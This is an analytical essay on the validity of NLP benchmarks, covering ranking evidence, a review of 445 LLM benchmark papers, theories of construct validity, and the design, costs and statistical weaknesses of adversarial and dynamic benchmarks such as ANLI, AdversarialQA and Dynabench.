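Behavioural tests can't settle Bender and Koller's claim that a model trained only on form can't learn meaning. If a model answers every question correctly, they can attribute its success to skill with form. If it fails when a question is slightly reworded, a defender of the model can reply that it understands meaning imperfectly, as a tired reader does. Brittleness therefore doesn't prove the claim, and a high SuperGLUE score wouldn't refute it, even if the model also withstood every rewording.

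The claim is also limited to systems trained only to predict text. BERT's benchmark scores came after fine-tuning on labels that people had supplied, and instruction-tuned models have had further training too. Whether such training provides the missing connection to intent is disputed, but the argument about benchmarks doesn't depend on the answer, since its fourth step can use "understanding" in the ordinary sense of being able to work out what a text says and implies.

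### Scores as rankings

Defenders of benchmarks can give up claims about how capable a model is in absolute terms. Developers mostly want to know which of two methods is better, and they can learn that from a test even if its scores mean little on their own.

ImageNet provides good evidence for this defence. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues in which 16 models trained on ImageNet ranked in almost exactly the same order on other image tasks. Salaudeen and Hardt built an alternative dataset, ImageNot, and trained six influential model designs on it from scratch. The newer designs improved on the older ones by about as much as they had on ImageNet. But absolute scores dropped sharply on new data. The evidence from SQuAD is similar. XLNet led BiDAF by even more on Amazon reviews than on Wikipedia.

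This means much of what researchers said about progress between 2018 and 2021 still stands, but a ranking can't show whether the best system is good enough. Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, observes that 80 percent accuracy might satisfy a botanist classifying irises but not a person deciding which mushrooms to eat.

Rankings are also less reliable when models have similar scores. Large differences between models remain when the test questions are paraphrased, but small ones can depend on formatting. The 100 copies of BERT that scored nearly the same on MNLI scored very differently on HANS. Even on ImageNet, where about a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, the gains from one model to the next shrank when experts allowed several correct labels per image.

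The headline claim that machines beat people is also a ranking, with people as one of the entries. The evidence that rankings carry over to new data comes from comparing models with other models, which share much of their training and many of their weaknesses. People don't have this much in common with the models, and XLNet's tie with them on SQuAD did not carry over to Amazon reviews. The evidence therefore supports the claim that XLNet was better than BiDAF, but not the claim that it matched people.

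### A review of 445 benchmarks

Newer benchmarks often have the same gap between task and claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers on benchmarks for large language models, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The experts selected these from the 522 papers left after a keyword search and a language model had screened 46,114.

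| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 percent took all their items from easily available data. Such data can leave out part of the ability being tested. For example, the AIME mathematics competition forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it therefore does not measure how well the model would handle large numbers.

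Benchmark scores can also depend on skills the benchmark isn't meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a particular format, and a model may know the answer but get the format wrong. The researchers recommend testing formatting separately, or letting models try again, so that formatting errors don't count as errors of reasoning.

The review measures how common these practices are, but not how much they distorted any score. Its categories also involve judgement. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Coding disagreements can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 78 percent with a definition and 16 percent with any statistics, but differences of a few points are too small to interpret.

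### Rival theories of validity

Researchers who think benchmarks need construct validity disagree about what it requires. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three theories. According to the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal theory, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because studies of their internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. Messick and Kane avoid this problem by asking only whether the evidence supports an interpretation of the scores, but Freiesleben thinks they offer too little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

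Freiesleben therefore favours Cronbach and Meehl's network, and wants researchers to draw it before they write test items. Freiesleben suggests starting from a theory of human abilities that links reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and to other broad abilities, such as working memory. Borsboom has objected that such networks rarely define a psychological term precisely. Freiesleben replies that the networks for humans are sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many tasks, but it is easy to run one model on many benchmarks.

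The more serious problem is that a network based on people may not fit machines. Freiesleben accepts that the human and machine networks may differ, but wants to start with the human one because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect of it what they would expect of a person.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) discusses two ways to analyze benchmark scores. The first is factor analysis, which psychologists use to look for a few hidden quantities that explain why some test scores rise and fall together. Applied to language models, it tends to produce a main factor that mostly tracks the number of parameters, because larger models do better at nearly everything. The second is to predict scores from model size, but methods that do this ignore measurement error and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks.

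Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size influences a set of capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, with room for error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the size-based method. It is therefore a better summary of the scores, but identifying one of its factors as "reasoning" still depends on a theory of what reasoning involves.

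For the scores of 2018 to 2021, the choice of theory makes little difference. Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, BERT's failure on HANS is evidence against its MNLI score, because anyone who can judge entailment should know that paying a doctor differs from being paid by one. Under Kane's approach, the third link is unsupported. Borsboom's approach depends on what caused the right answers, and Niven and Kao's negated claims showed that the wording of the options caused them on the benchmark they studied. The choice of theory is more likely to matter for abilities such as reasoning or moral judgement, where researchers have not yet agreed on what a model with the ability would do.

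## How tests renewed against current models work

The proposed remedy for fixed test sets is to renew the tests against the best current models. The usual method is adversarial data collection, in which people write items to try to make a given model fail, and other people check the items. Repeating this in rounds, with a better model each time, produces a dynamic benchmark. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three such rounds to build ANLI, the natural language inference (NLI) dataset on which recent models still score well below 100 percent.

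### One item from start to finish

In ANLI's second round, for example, the researchers fine-tuned several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points to serve as the target model, which writers would try to defeat. A randomly chosen copy answered each attempt, which made it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of a single copy.

They then gave a passage and a target label to a writer hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website. The Wikipedia passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which work at a distance. The label was "contradiction", which the instructions explained as "definitely incorrect".

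The writer had to produce a hypothesis that fitted this label but that the model would label differently, and submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The website showed the probability the model assigned to each label, and "entailment" had the highest. If the model had been right, the writer would have tried again with the same passage and label, up to ten times. Because it was wrong, the writer explained why it had probably made the error, and other workers checked the item.

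One of the first two checkers chose "contradiction" and the other chose "neutral". A third chose "contradiction", so the item counted as a verified model error and earned the writer a bonus. The "neutral" vote was defensible, since the passage doesn't say that melee weapons are useless at a distance. Checkers could also overrule a writer by agreeing on another label, and the researchers threw out items on which nobody agreed.

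After collecting enough items, the researchers built the round's test set only from verified errors. The training set also included items the model had got right. They then trained a stronger model on the enlarged data, chose new passages and started again.

In the second and third rounds, the target models disagreed with the writer on about 17 percent of items, but checkers confirmed that the model was wrong on only about 8 percent. Without this checking, about half of the apparent model failures could have been the writers' own mistakes.

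A cheaper alternative is adversarial filtering, in which researchers take an existing dataset and remove the items that are easy for a model. Filtering can only select from what people have already written, whereas a writer who sees the model's answers can write new items that target a weakness.

### Three rounds of ANLI

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, with round 2 added to its training |
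| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and instructions |
| Items in the dataset | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because the passages were more varied. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9 percent. Nie and colleagues take the growing number of attempts as another sign that the models were improving, but they had raised the limit from five attempts to ten after round 1, which alone would increase the average.

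The next table gives accuracy on the finished test sets and on the two older benchmarks. Guessing would score about 33 percent. "All" means SNLI, MNLI, a fact-checking dataset called FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI.

| Model | Training data | SNLI | MNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 91.3 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 92.6 | 90.8 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
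| RoBERTa | All | 92.6 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet | All | 91.8 | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All | 71.4 | 60.2 | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because the test consists entirely of items that this copy of BERT got wrong. RoBERTa's score of 47.6 percent on the same items is more informative, because RoBERTa was not the target in that round. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa still scored under 50 percent on rounds 2 and 3, although it scored over 90 percent on SNLI and MNLI.

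In the last row, a version of RoBERTa that was given only the hypotheses came within 3 points of the full model on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues conclude that these tests are so hard that the premise hardly helps. But the result also means that cues in the hypotheses could account for much of what the full model gained from training on ANLI. These cues differ from those in SNLI and MNLI, since a hypothesis-only model trained on those two datasets did no better than guessing on ANLI. Writers trying to defeat a model evidently have habits too, although these reveal less about the correct label than the habits of SNLI's writers.

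To check whether models had learned individual writers' habits, Nie and colleagues kept some writers' work out of the training data. The three models trained on all of that data scored 3 to 5 points lower on these writers' items than on the whole ANLI test set. The researchers call the difference negligible, but that seems to understate it, since the models scored only about 20 points above chance.

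### Beat the AI

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the method to SQuAD's task of finding an answer in a passage. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models trained on SQuAD (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa). The resulting dataset is usually called AdversarialQA.

A writer read a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, typed a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the question, and a program compared the two answers. The model won if the F1 score for their overlap was above 40 percent. This lenient threshold kept writers from winning when the model's answer differed only slightly from theirs. For example, if the writer highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", F1 would be 80 percent and the model would win. Writers earned $2 for up to five winning questions.

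Three more people tried to answer each development and test question, and the researchers dropped any question for which none of them gave the writer's answer. The table gives the share of attempts that writers won and the F1 scores of people and RoBERTa on the test questions.

| Target model | Writers' success rate | People | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and all three new sets |
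|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5 | 64.3 | 74.1 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9 | 43.5 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7 | 26.7 | 52.7 |

Better target models were harder to beat, and the questions that beat them were also harder for people. But people's scores fell by less than 5 points from the first row to the last, while those of the SQuAD-trained RoBERTa fell by almost 38. The extra training data raised RoBERTa's scores on all three new tests, and its SQuAD score stayed at about 87.

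The 26.7 in the last row is the average score of ten new copies of RoBERTa, trained the same way as the target but from different random starting points. The target itself scored 5.9, so some of the failures that writers found were specific to its training run and not general weaknesses of RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues suggest targeting several models at once, as Nie and colleagues did from their second round on.

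### Dynabench

Both datasets became starting points for Dynabench, a web platform that Facebook launched in September 2020. Kiela and colleagues opened it with four tasks. For NLI, they began a fourth round of ANLI, with models of two designs as targets. For question answering, they continued from AdversarialQA, with a RoBERTa model trained on its questions as the target.

The third task was to classify reviews as positive, negative or neutral. An example from Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) is a review that praises a restaurant's tacos and ends "It stinks I won't be able to go back there anytime soon!" Writers could invent a sentence or edit one from a real review, and editing produced more varied language.

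The fourth task, detecting hate speech, depends so much on context that the organisers hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. After the first round, the analysts made a small edit to about half of the entries that reversed the correct label, much as the makers of contrast sets do.

Dynabench's main measure is the validated model error rate:

$$\text{vMER} = \frac{\text{model errors that other people confirmed}}{\text{all items that people wrote}}$$

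| Task | Validated model error rate | Items | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| NLI | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |

The writers were trying to make the model fail, so a rate of 35 percent does not mean that it misreads 35 percent of reviews. The rates also do not show which task is hardest, because the target models, writers and websites differed across tasks.

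The 33.24 percent figure for NLI is also hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 9.52 percent in ANLI's own paper. Nearly all of the 170,294 items come from ANLI's three rounds, and the fourth round had added only about 1,000. Even if the models had failed all of those, the rate would have risen to only about 10 percent. The two papers must have counted differently, so the higher figure isn't evidence that NLI models had become easier to defeat.

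Collecting data this way costs more. Writing and checking one item cost about $1.00 for ANLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $0.50 for SNLI, according to figures that Kiela and colleagues got from the datasets' makers. Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or $0.75 each, but had other people check only the 6,000 set aside for development and testing. Kiela and colleagues expect costs to rise with each round as models get harder to beat, and hope the tests will last long enough to justify the expense.

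One way to speed up collection is to give the writers a language model as an assistant. *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, a conference talk (Kiela, 2022), described an experiment in which the assistant suggested questions and answers. In ordinary collection, where writers weren't trying to defeat the target model, it made confirmed errors on 0.63 percent of the questions. When writers tried to defeat it with the assistant's help, the figure was 6.08 percent, and the median time per question was 22 percent shorter. By a rough calculation, each confirmed error took about a twelfth as long to find as in ordinary collection.

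### The case for renewal

Accuracy on a random sample measures a system's average performance. Kiela and colleagues, who support dynamic benchmarks, argue that worst-case performance matters more when a critical system deals with people. This is persuasive for a hate speech filter, for example, because users may reword a banned message until it gets through. How often a determined person can defeat the filter is close to what its operator needs to know. The argument is weaker when users have no reason to trick the system, and average accuracy on typical requests may then be the better guide.

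Adversarial writers also find failures that nobody had listed. McCoy and colleagues had to suspect that models used the word-overlap rule before they could build HANS to test for it, whereas ANLI's writers needed only a passage and a model to test. In one round 3 item, a news report describes a biker who collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." The model wrongly answered "neutral". An expert listing skills to check would probably not have included knowing that lampposts don't move.

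An expert analyzed 500 of the writers' items from each round. In round 1, 38 percent of the items depended on numbers, mostly dates and ages, compared with 10 percent in round 3. The share that required outside knowledge or additional facts rose from 53 to 63 percent. Some of this shift probably came from the passages, since 72 percent of them contained numbers in round 1 and only 42 percent did in round 3.

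The boldest claim for renewed tests is that they can keep challenging models indefinitely. When Facebook released ANLI, Meta AI (2020) called the task "impossible to saturate". In its Dynabench announcement two months later, it repeated the claim for the platform and compared a fixed benchmark to a written exam, which a student can pass by memorising facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions.

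Renewing a test can keep it difficult for as long as people can find models' errors and somebody pays them to look. Without another round, the latest test set becomes a fixed one that was harder at the start. RoBERTa scored within 5 points of people on the questions written to defeat BiDAF, a weaker model, and Bartolo and colleagues warned that sets collected against weak models could become outdated.

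Finally, the failures can become training data for better models, and testing those models would expose subtler failures. Meta AI calls this a "virtuous cycle". There is fairly good evidence that such data help, at least for question answering. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions at a time and tested it on questions that had defeated RoBERTa and on real questions that people had typed into Google.

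| Training questions | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | F1 on Google users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Training on questions that had defeated the old BiDAF model helped with RoBERTa's weaknesses almost as much as training on questions written to defeat RoBERTa. Data collected against one model can therefore remain useful after that model is outdated. The BiDAF questions also helped most on ordinary questions, where the RoBERTa questions brought no gain.

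The evidence for NLI is mixed. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on a separate test of reasoning about numbers from 62.1 to 80.6 percent, but barely changed its scores on negation and word-overlap tests. Even the gain on numbers is doubtful, because Liu and colleagues had found that simple rules can answer most of that test, and Nie and colleagues had tuned their models on that test's development items.

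Three rounds are too few to show whether repeating the cycle keeps helping. In the same 2022 talk, Kiela described an experiment led by Eric Wallace that ran for 20 rounds on NLI, using only ten passages so that the researchers could afford it. The models kept improving on a test set written by experts, and the adversarial data were more varied and had fewer artifacts than data collected without a model. However, the result may not carry over to a benchmark with thousands of passages.

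### What became of the platform

Dynabench grew quickly at first. In September 2021, Facebook AI (2021) invited outside researchers to set up their own tasks. By the time *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) described the new tools for this, the platform had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of data collection, and some 5,600 crowdworkers had contributed 559,229 items. From then on, task owners had to find and pay their own writers.

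Many of the newer projects didn't use adversarial writers. A machine translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs used Dynabench to score its entries and collected no data there. Facebook then handed the platform to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for benchmarks of computer hardware. The consortium planned to use it for DataPerf, a set of competitions to improve datasets instead of models. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, which announced the 2023 competitions, describes Dynabench as a project for hosting leaderboards of this kind.

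Dynabench hosted one more clearly adversarial project, Adversarial Nibbler, which *DataPerf* (2022) describes. Its organisers asked the public for harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. But the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters, used Dynabench only to receive and rank entries. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers wanted a "dynamic leaderboard", meaning one that would stay open after the competition ended.

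MLCommons later merged the Dynabench and DataPerf groups. The merged group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, lists goals that include three new Dynabench tasks a year and a "sustainable funding model for ongoing research". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported Amazon's announcement that it would close Mechanical Turk, where both ANLI and AdversarialQA had found their writers, on 30 September 2026.

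ANLI has since become a fixed benchmark. The studies from 2024 and 2026 that tested newer models on it used the original three rounds, which targeted BERT and RoBERTa. One item in round 2 is about *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film of the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* "is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the official label is "entailment", which was correct in 2019 but is now out of date.

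## Objections to adversarial renewal

Every item in ANLI's test sets was included because a BERT or RoBERTa model got it wrong in 2019. Critics of adversarial renewal argue that choosing items this way creates problems. How much these problems matter depends on how the items are used. An absolute score is supposed to show how often a model is right, but it no longer does when testers choose items because models failed them. A ranking of models can still be valid, but it is less reliable if the items put particular models at a disadvantage or have disputed labels. When the items are used as training data, critics question whether later rounds keep helping and whether the gains extend to ordinary text.

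### Failure by construction

Suppose two models, A and B, each get 10 percent of a source's items wrong, and their errors are independent. Out of 10,000 items, each model fails 1,000, including about 100 that both fail. The table shows the percentage each model would score on tests built from these items.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 90 | 90 |
| Items that A failed | 0 | 90 |
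| Items that B failed | 90 | 0 |
| Items that either failed | 47 | 47 |
| Items that both failed | 0 | 0 |

A test made of model A's errors can put A 90 points below an equally able model. A's score of zero is uninformative, because any model scores zero on a test of its own errors. Bowman points out that a careful human reader would also score zero on a test made of items where that reader disagreed with the majority label. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

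Researchers have used scores on adversarial test sets to draw general conclusions about language models. Bowman found one paper that cited ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the test's writers had chosen the items.

B's score of 90 on A's errors equals its accuracy on the whole source only because the two models' errors are independent. If B shared half of A's errors, it would score 50 on the same test, with no change in that accuracy. Nobody can calculate a model's accuracy on the whole source from its score on such a test without knowing how far the two models' errors overlap.

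Real models can share many of their errors. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik et al., 2021) reports exact-match scores for three models on ordinary questions and on questions that had fooled BERT.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Questions that had fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | 73.5 | 7.3 |
| ELECTRA | 74.2 | 7.5 |

If the models' errors had been independent and the questions otherwise similar, RoBERTa would have scored about 73 on the second set. The models may share weaknesses, or the writers may have produced questions that were hard for any model of the time. These figures can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the handicap specific to BERT was about 7 points, which is far less than in the example with A and B but enough to put BERT clearly last among three models that had been within a point of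 each other.

Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting test items that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They criticize both asking writers to defeat a model and using programs to filter out the items it gets right. They worry that developers could rank higher with models that are "different without being better".

Suppose that a developer repairs half of A's errors without adding any new ones. The improved model fails 5 percent of the source's items and scores 50 on the test of A's old errors. A rival's model fails 20 percent of the source's items, independently of A, and scores 80 on the same test. It makes four times as many errors on the source's items but scores 30 points higher on the test. Bowman and Dahl suggest that somebody might do this on purpose by pretraining the new model on text that the target model never saw, so that the two share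 fewer mistakes. The overlap between the errors of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA suggests that this would take some effort.

A test built from a target model's failures also tends to leave out what that model already does well. If the target handles negation, writers get no credit for simple items about it, so few such items reach the test. The test may then fail to show that a later model can't handle negation.

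Kiela and colleagues anticipated many of these objections when they proposed Dynabench. To keep testing old skills, they would evaluate each model on all earlier rounds and on any good fixed test set, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. They compare this to software testing, where throwing away old tests after writing new ones would be a bad idea. Earlier rounds do test skills that an earlier target model lacked. But if every target model had a skill, no round will test it much, and the plan then depends on the fixed test sets. This weakens step 5 of the argument, which blames those sets for being fixed.

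Kiela and colleagues would address the handicap by having writers target several models of different designs at once. In the example, a test of the items that either A or B failed gives both models 47 percent, which restores the tie. But a new model that independently fails 10 percent of items would still score 90 percent. They accept that they can't account for models that don't exist yet, and call this "a very valid criticism". They assume that a group of good models will have weaknesses close enough to those of its successors, but don't guarantee it.

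They also recommend combining adversarial items with ordinary ones, to measure both average and worst-case performance. A single pooled score would not remove the handicap. If half the test were a random sample and the other half were A's errors, A would score 45 and B 90. Separate scores for the two halves would at least show that the models tie on ordinary items.

Dynabench's validated model error rate avoids the automatic zero because it also counts the items that the model got right, but it depends on how skilled and persistent the writers are. Bowman and Dahl see a place for adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Writers would try to defeat every system, so none would have a special handicap. They suggest holding such competitions occasionally, with frequent testing on an ordinary benchmark in between.

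"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) proposes four criteria for a sound benchmark. Adversarial collection helps mainly with one of them, the power to detect real differences between systems. When systems score around 80 percent, a few thousand items are typically enough to detect a gain of one point. But selecting items that systems get wrong can narrow a test's coverage of the task, and it also selects mislabeled items unless checkers catch them. Making items harder does not by itself address social bias.

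Meeting the criteria directly would be expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour, even with optimistic assumptions about speed. Providing a bias test is not enough either. SuperGLUE included one for gender bias, but most papers that reported SuperGLUE scores left out its result.

### Contested items and unstable rankings

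In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of target model matters. They used 18 pretrained models as targets, or "adversaries", from a tiny one trained on a million words to the largest versions of DeBERTa. They could try this many because adversarial filtering uses a program to filter an existing dataset, so they didn't need to hire new writers.

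For each adversary, they fine-tuned the model on a small part of a dataset's training items and used its internal representation of each item as the input to many simple classifiers. They trained the classifiers on random subsets of the data and gave every other item a predictability score:

$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{classifiers that label item } i \text{ correctly}}{\text{classifiers that label item } i}$$

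The program removed test items whose score reached a set threshold and repeated the process on the rest. For most adversaries, the first pass removed more than half of the items. Phang and colleagues then tested fully fine-tuned versions of all 18 models on the remaining items.

On the full MNLI set, 16 of the 18 models had scored above 80 percent. After the set was filtered with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa, no model scored above 45 percent, and guessing would score about 33 percent. The models' ranking on MNLI and SNLI changed greatly from one adversary to the next. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, most models stayed far above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

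Some of this instability is to be expected on a very hard test. With strong adversaries, all the models' MNLI scores fell between about 35 and 45 percent. Eighteen models spaced evenly over that range would be about 0.6 points apart. On a filtered test of 1,000 items, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could reorder many of the models. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this bunching contributes to the distorted rankings. The cause makes little difference to somebody who needs a ranking, but a larger test would reduce the reordering due to chance.

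Models did worse on tests filtered with their own pretrained version, and chance does not explain the drop. Apart from the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, they generally dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose. Phang and colleagues advise against judging an adversarial dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to make it.

Filtering also tended to keep items with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each item in the MNLI and SNLI sets. Agreement was consistently high on the items that the filtering program removed in its first pass. Among the items it kept, agreement fell as the adversaries got stronger.

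Better models could make this worse. Suppose 5 percent of a dataset's items are contested and any model disagrees with the official label on half of those. The table shows what happens when testers keep only a model's errors.

| Target's error rate on clear items | Contested items among its errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 1% | 72% |

As the target model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but the items on which people disagree remain. A test built from the errors of an excellent model could therefore consist mostly of these contested items, and a leading score on it would show little more than an ability to guess the majority's view.

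Phang and colleagues could not tell whether their low-agreement items were ambiguous, mislabelled or simply difficult, since people also make careless mistakes on hard items. Such items are misleading because a single answer is marked as right. Phang and colleagues do not think testers must discard them. Testers could instead collect more labels for them and have models predict how opinions divide.

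These results are strongest for filtering. When people write the items, they can aim for clear answers, and others check their labels. But checking can still let disputed items through. Suppose 70 percent of people would agree with a writer's label and 30 percent would choose another. ANLI's rule requires two of up to three checkers to agree with the writer, so the item would pass about 78 percent of the time. If the writer held the minority view, it would still pass about 22 percent of the time.

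Phang and colleagues also tested their models on two human-written datasets, ANLI and AdversarialQA. Both were harder than ordinary tests for all the models, and stronger models still did relatively better. RoBERTa scored well below chance on ANLI's second and third rounds, where it was the target, while most other models scored at about chance. But the writers had targeted only two of the 18 models tested, and neither was as strong as the adversaries that had most distorted the filtered rankings. The study therefore did not test whether items written against a very strong model would distort rankings in the same way.

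Collecting examples against several target models might make the rankings more stable and spread the handicap across those models, as Kiela and colleagues hoped. Phang and colleagues agree that this could help, but it would not solve the labelling problem, because examples selected to fool any strong model are more likely to have disputed labels.

Renewal also changes the test between rankings. Kiela and colleagues say this is probably the main obstacle to persuading other researchers to adopt dynamic benchmarks. They reply that machine translation researchers already manage with a new test set every year and do not compare 2014 scores with 2016 scores. They also propose that developers upload their models to Dynabench so that the platform can run old and new systems on the same items. That would solve the problem as long as the old models can still be run.

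### Why more rounds may not help

A renewed test that ranks models badly might still lead developers to build better ones. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) ask whether models necessarily keep improving over successive rounds. Their theory concerns the models the process produces, so it has no direct bearing on whether test scores are fair.

Their basic model of a dynamic benchmark repeats three steps:

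1. Developers train a model that gets at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the current data wrong.
2. Writers find all the items that this model gets wrong and return a representative sample of them.
3. The organisers mix these errors, in equal parts, with the original data and the errors from every earlier round.

At the end, the models' majority vote decides the answer to each item. The theory assumes that every item has a correct answer and that a perfect model is possible. It ignores the limits of small samples. The results below also require the original data to be close to the full range of items that matter.

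The majority of three models is wrong only if at least two of them fail the same item. The first model fails at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all items. Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's errors. If its overall error rate is at most $\varepsilon$, it can fail at most $2\varepsilon$ of either half, even if all its mistakes fall there. The third model trains on three equal parts and can fail at most $3\varepsilon$ of any one of them. Multiplying these shares gives a limit for each pair of models:

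$$\underbrace{\varepsilon \cdot 2\varepsilon}_{\text{first and second}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon \cdot 3\varepsilon}_{\text{first and third}} + \underbrace{2\varepsilon \cdot 3\varepsilon}_{\text{second and third}} = 11\varepsilon^2$$

Three rounds therefore reduce the error from the order of $\varepsilon$ to the order of $\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, an error rate of 10 percent ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) would become 1 percent. With the factor of 11 included, however, the proved limit is 11 percent, which is no improvement. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit falls from 1 percent to 0.11 percent, so the guarantee is useful.

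Continuing beyond three rounds may not reduce the error to a lower order. Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the majority's error never falls below $\varepsilon^2/8$, however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight the data. In these cases, all the models share a small core of errors, which a majority vote can't correct, and each model also makes many errors of its own. The core makes up at most $\varepsilon/2$ of each model's errors, or 5 percent when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Writers who report errors in proportion to their frequency therefore mostly report errors outside the core. The core then gets little weight in the next round's data, and the next model can fail on it again without exceeding its allowed error.

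The upper bound of $11\varepsilon^2$ is 88 times the lower bound of $\varepsilon^2/8$, so further rounds could still remove many errors in practice. The theory shows only that they are not guaranteed to reduce the error below the order of $\varepsilon^2$.

Kiela and colleagues argued that as long as earlier rounds still count, writers will keep exploiting weaknesses until any bias has been "fixed in the limit". In Shirali and colleagues' model, progress can stall even though the data from every round is kept. Their theory does support the more optimistic view if developers can train models that make no errors on the current data. In that case, no two models make the same mistake, so a majority vote among three is always right.

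Adversarial renewal works less well when the share of items with random labels exceeds $\varepsilon$, because no model can do well on those items and they keep returning among the errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that such items can come to make up a substantial, fixed share of the data, at least over a limited number of rounds. Models that train on this mixture may do badly on clear items. Phang and colleagues similarly found that stronger adversaries left behind more disputed items.

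A more elaborate design does better. The organisers run three rounds, combine the resulting models into a committee and ask writers to find the committee's errors. They then run three more rounds on data that include these errors, form a second committee, and repeat the process to form a third. The final answer is a vote among the three committees. A committee errs where most of its members do, so writers concentrate on these shared errors, which a sequence of single targets can miss.

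| Design | Order of the error | With ε = 0.1, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no adversarial rounds | ε | 10% |
| Three rounds | ε² | 1% |
| Any larger number of rounds in sequence, worst case | ε² | 1% |
| Three committees of three models | ε³ | 0.1% |

If each layer of committees squared the error, the error in the last row would be of order $\varepsilon^4$, but Shirali and colleagues prove that this design can't guarantee an error that small. It also requires training nine models one after another, and the organisers must wait for writers between models. The result gives some support to Dynabench's idea of targeting several models together, although the theory combines models from successive rounds rather than different designs from the same round.

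The results assume that developers and writers do their jobs perfectly, but real writers find only some of a model's errors and tend to find the ones they think to look for. This makes the negative results more troubling, since progress can stall even under ideal conditions, and makes the positive results a less reliable guide to practice.

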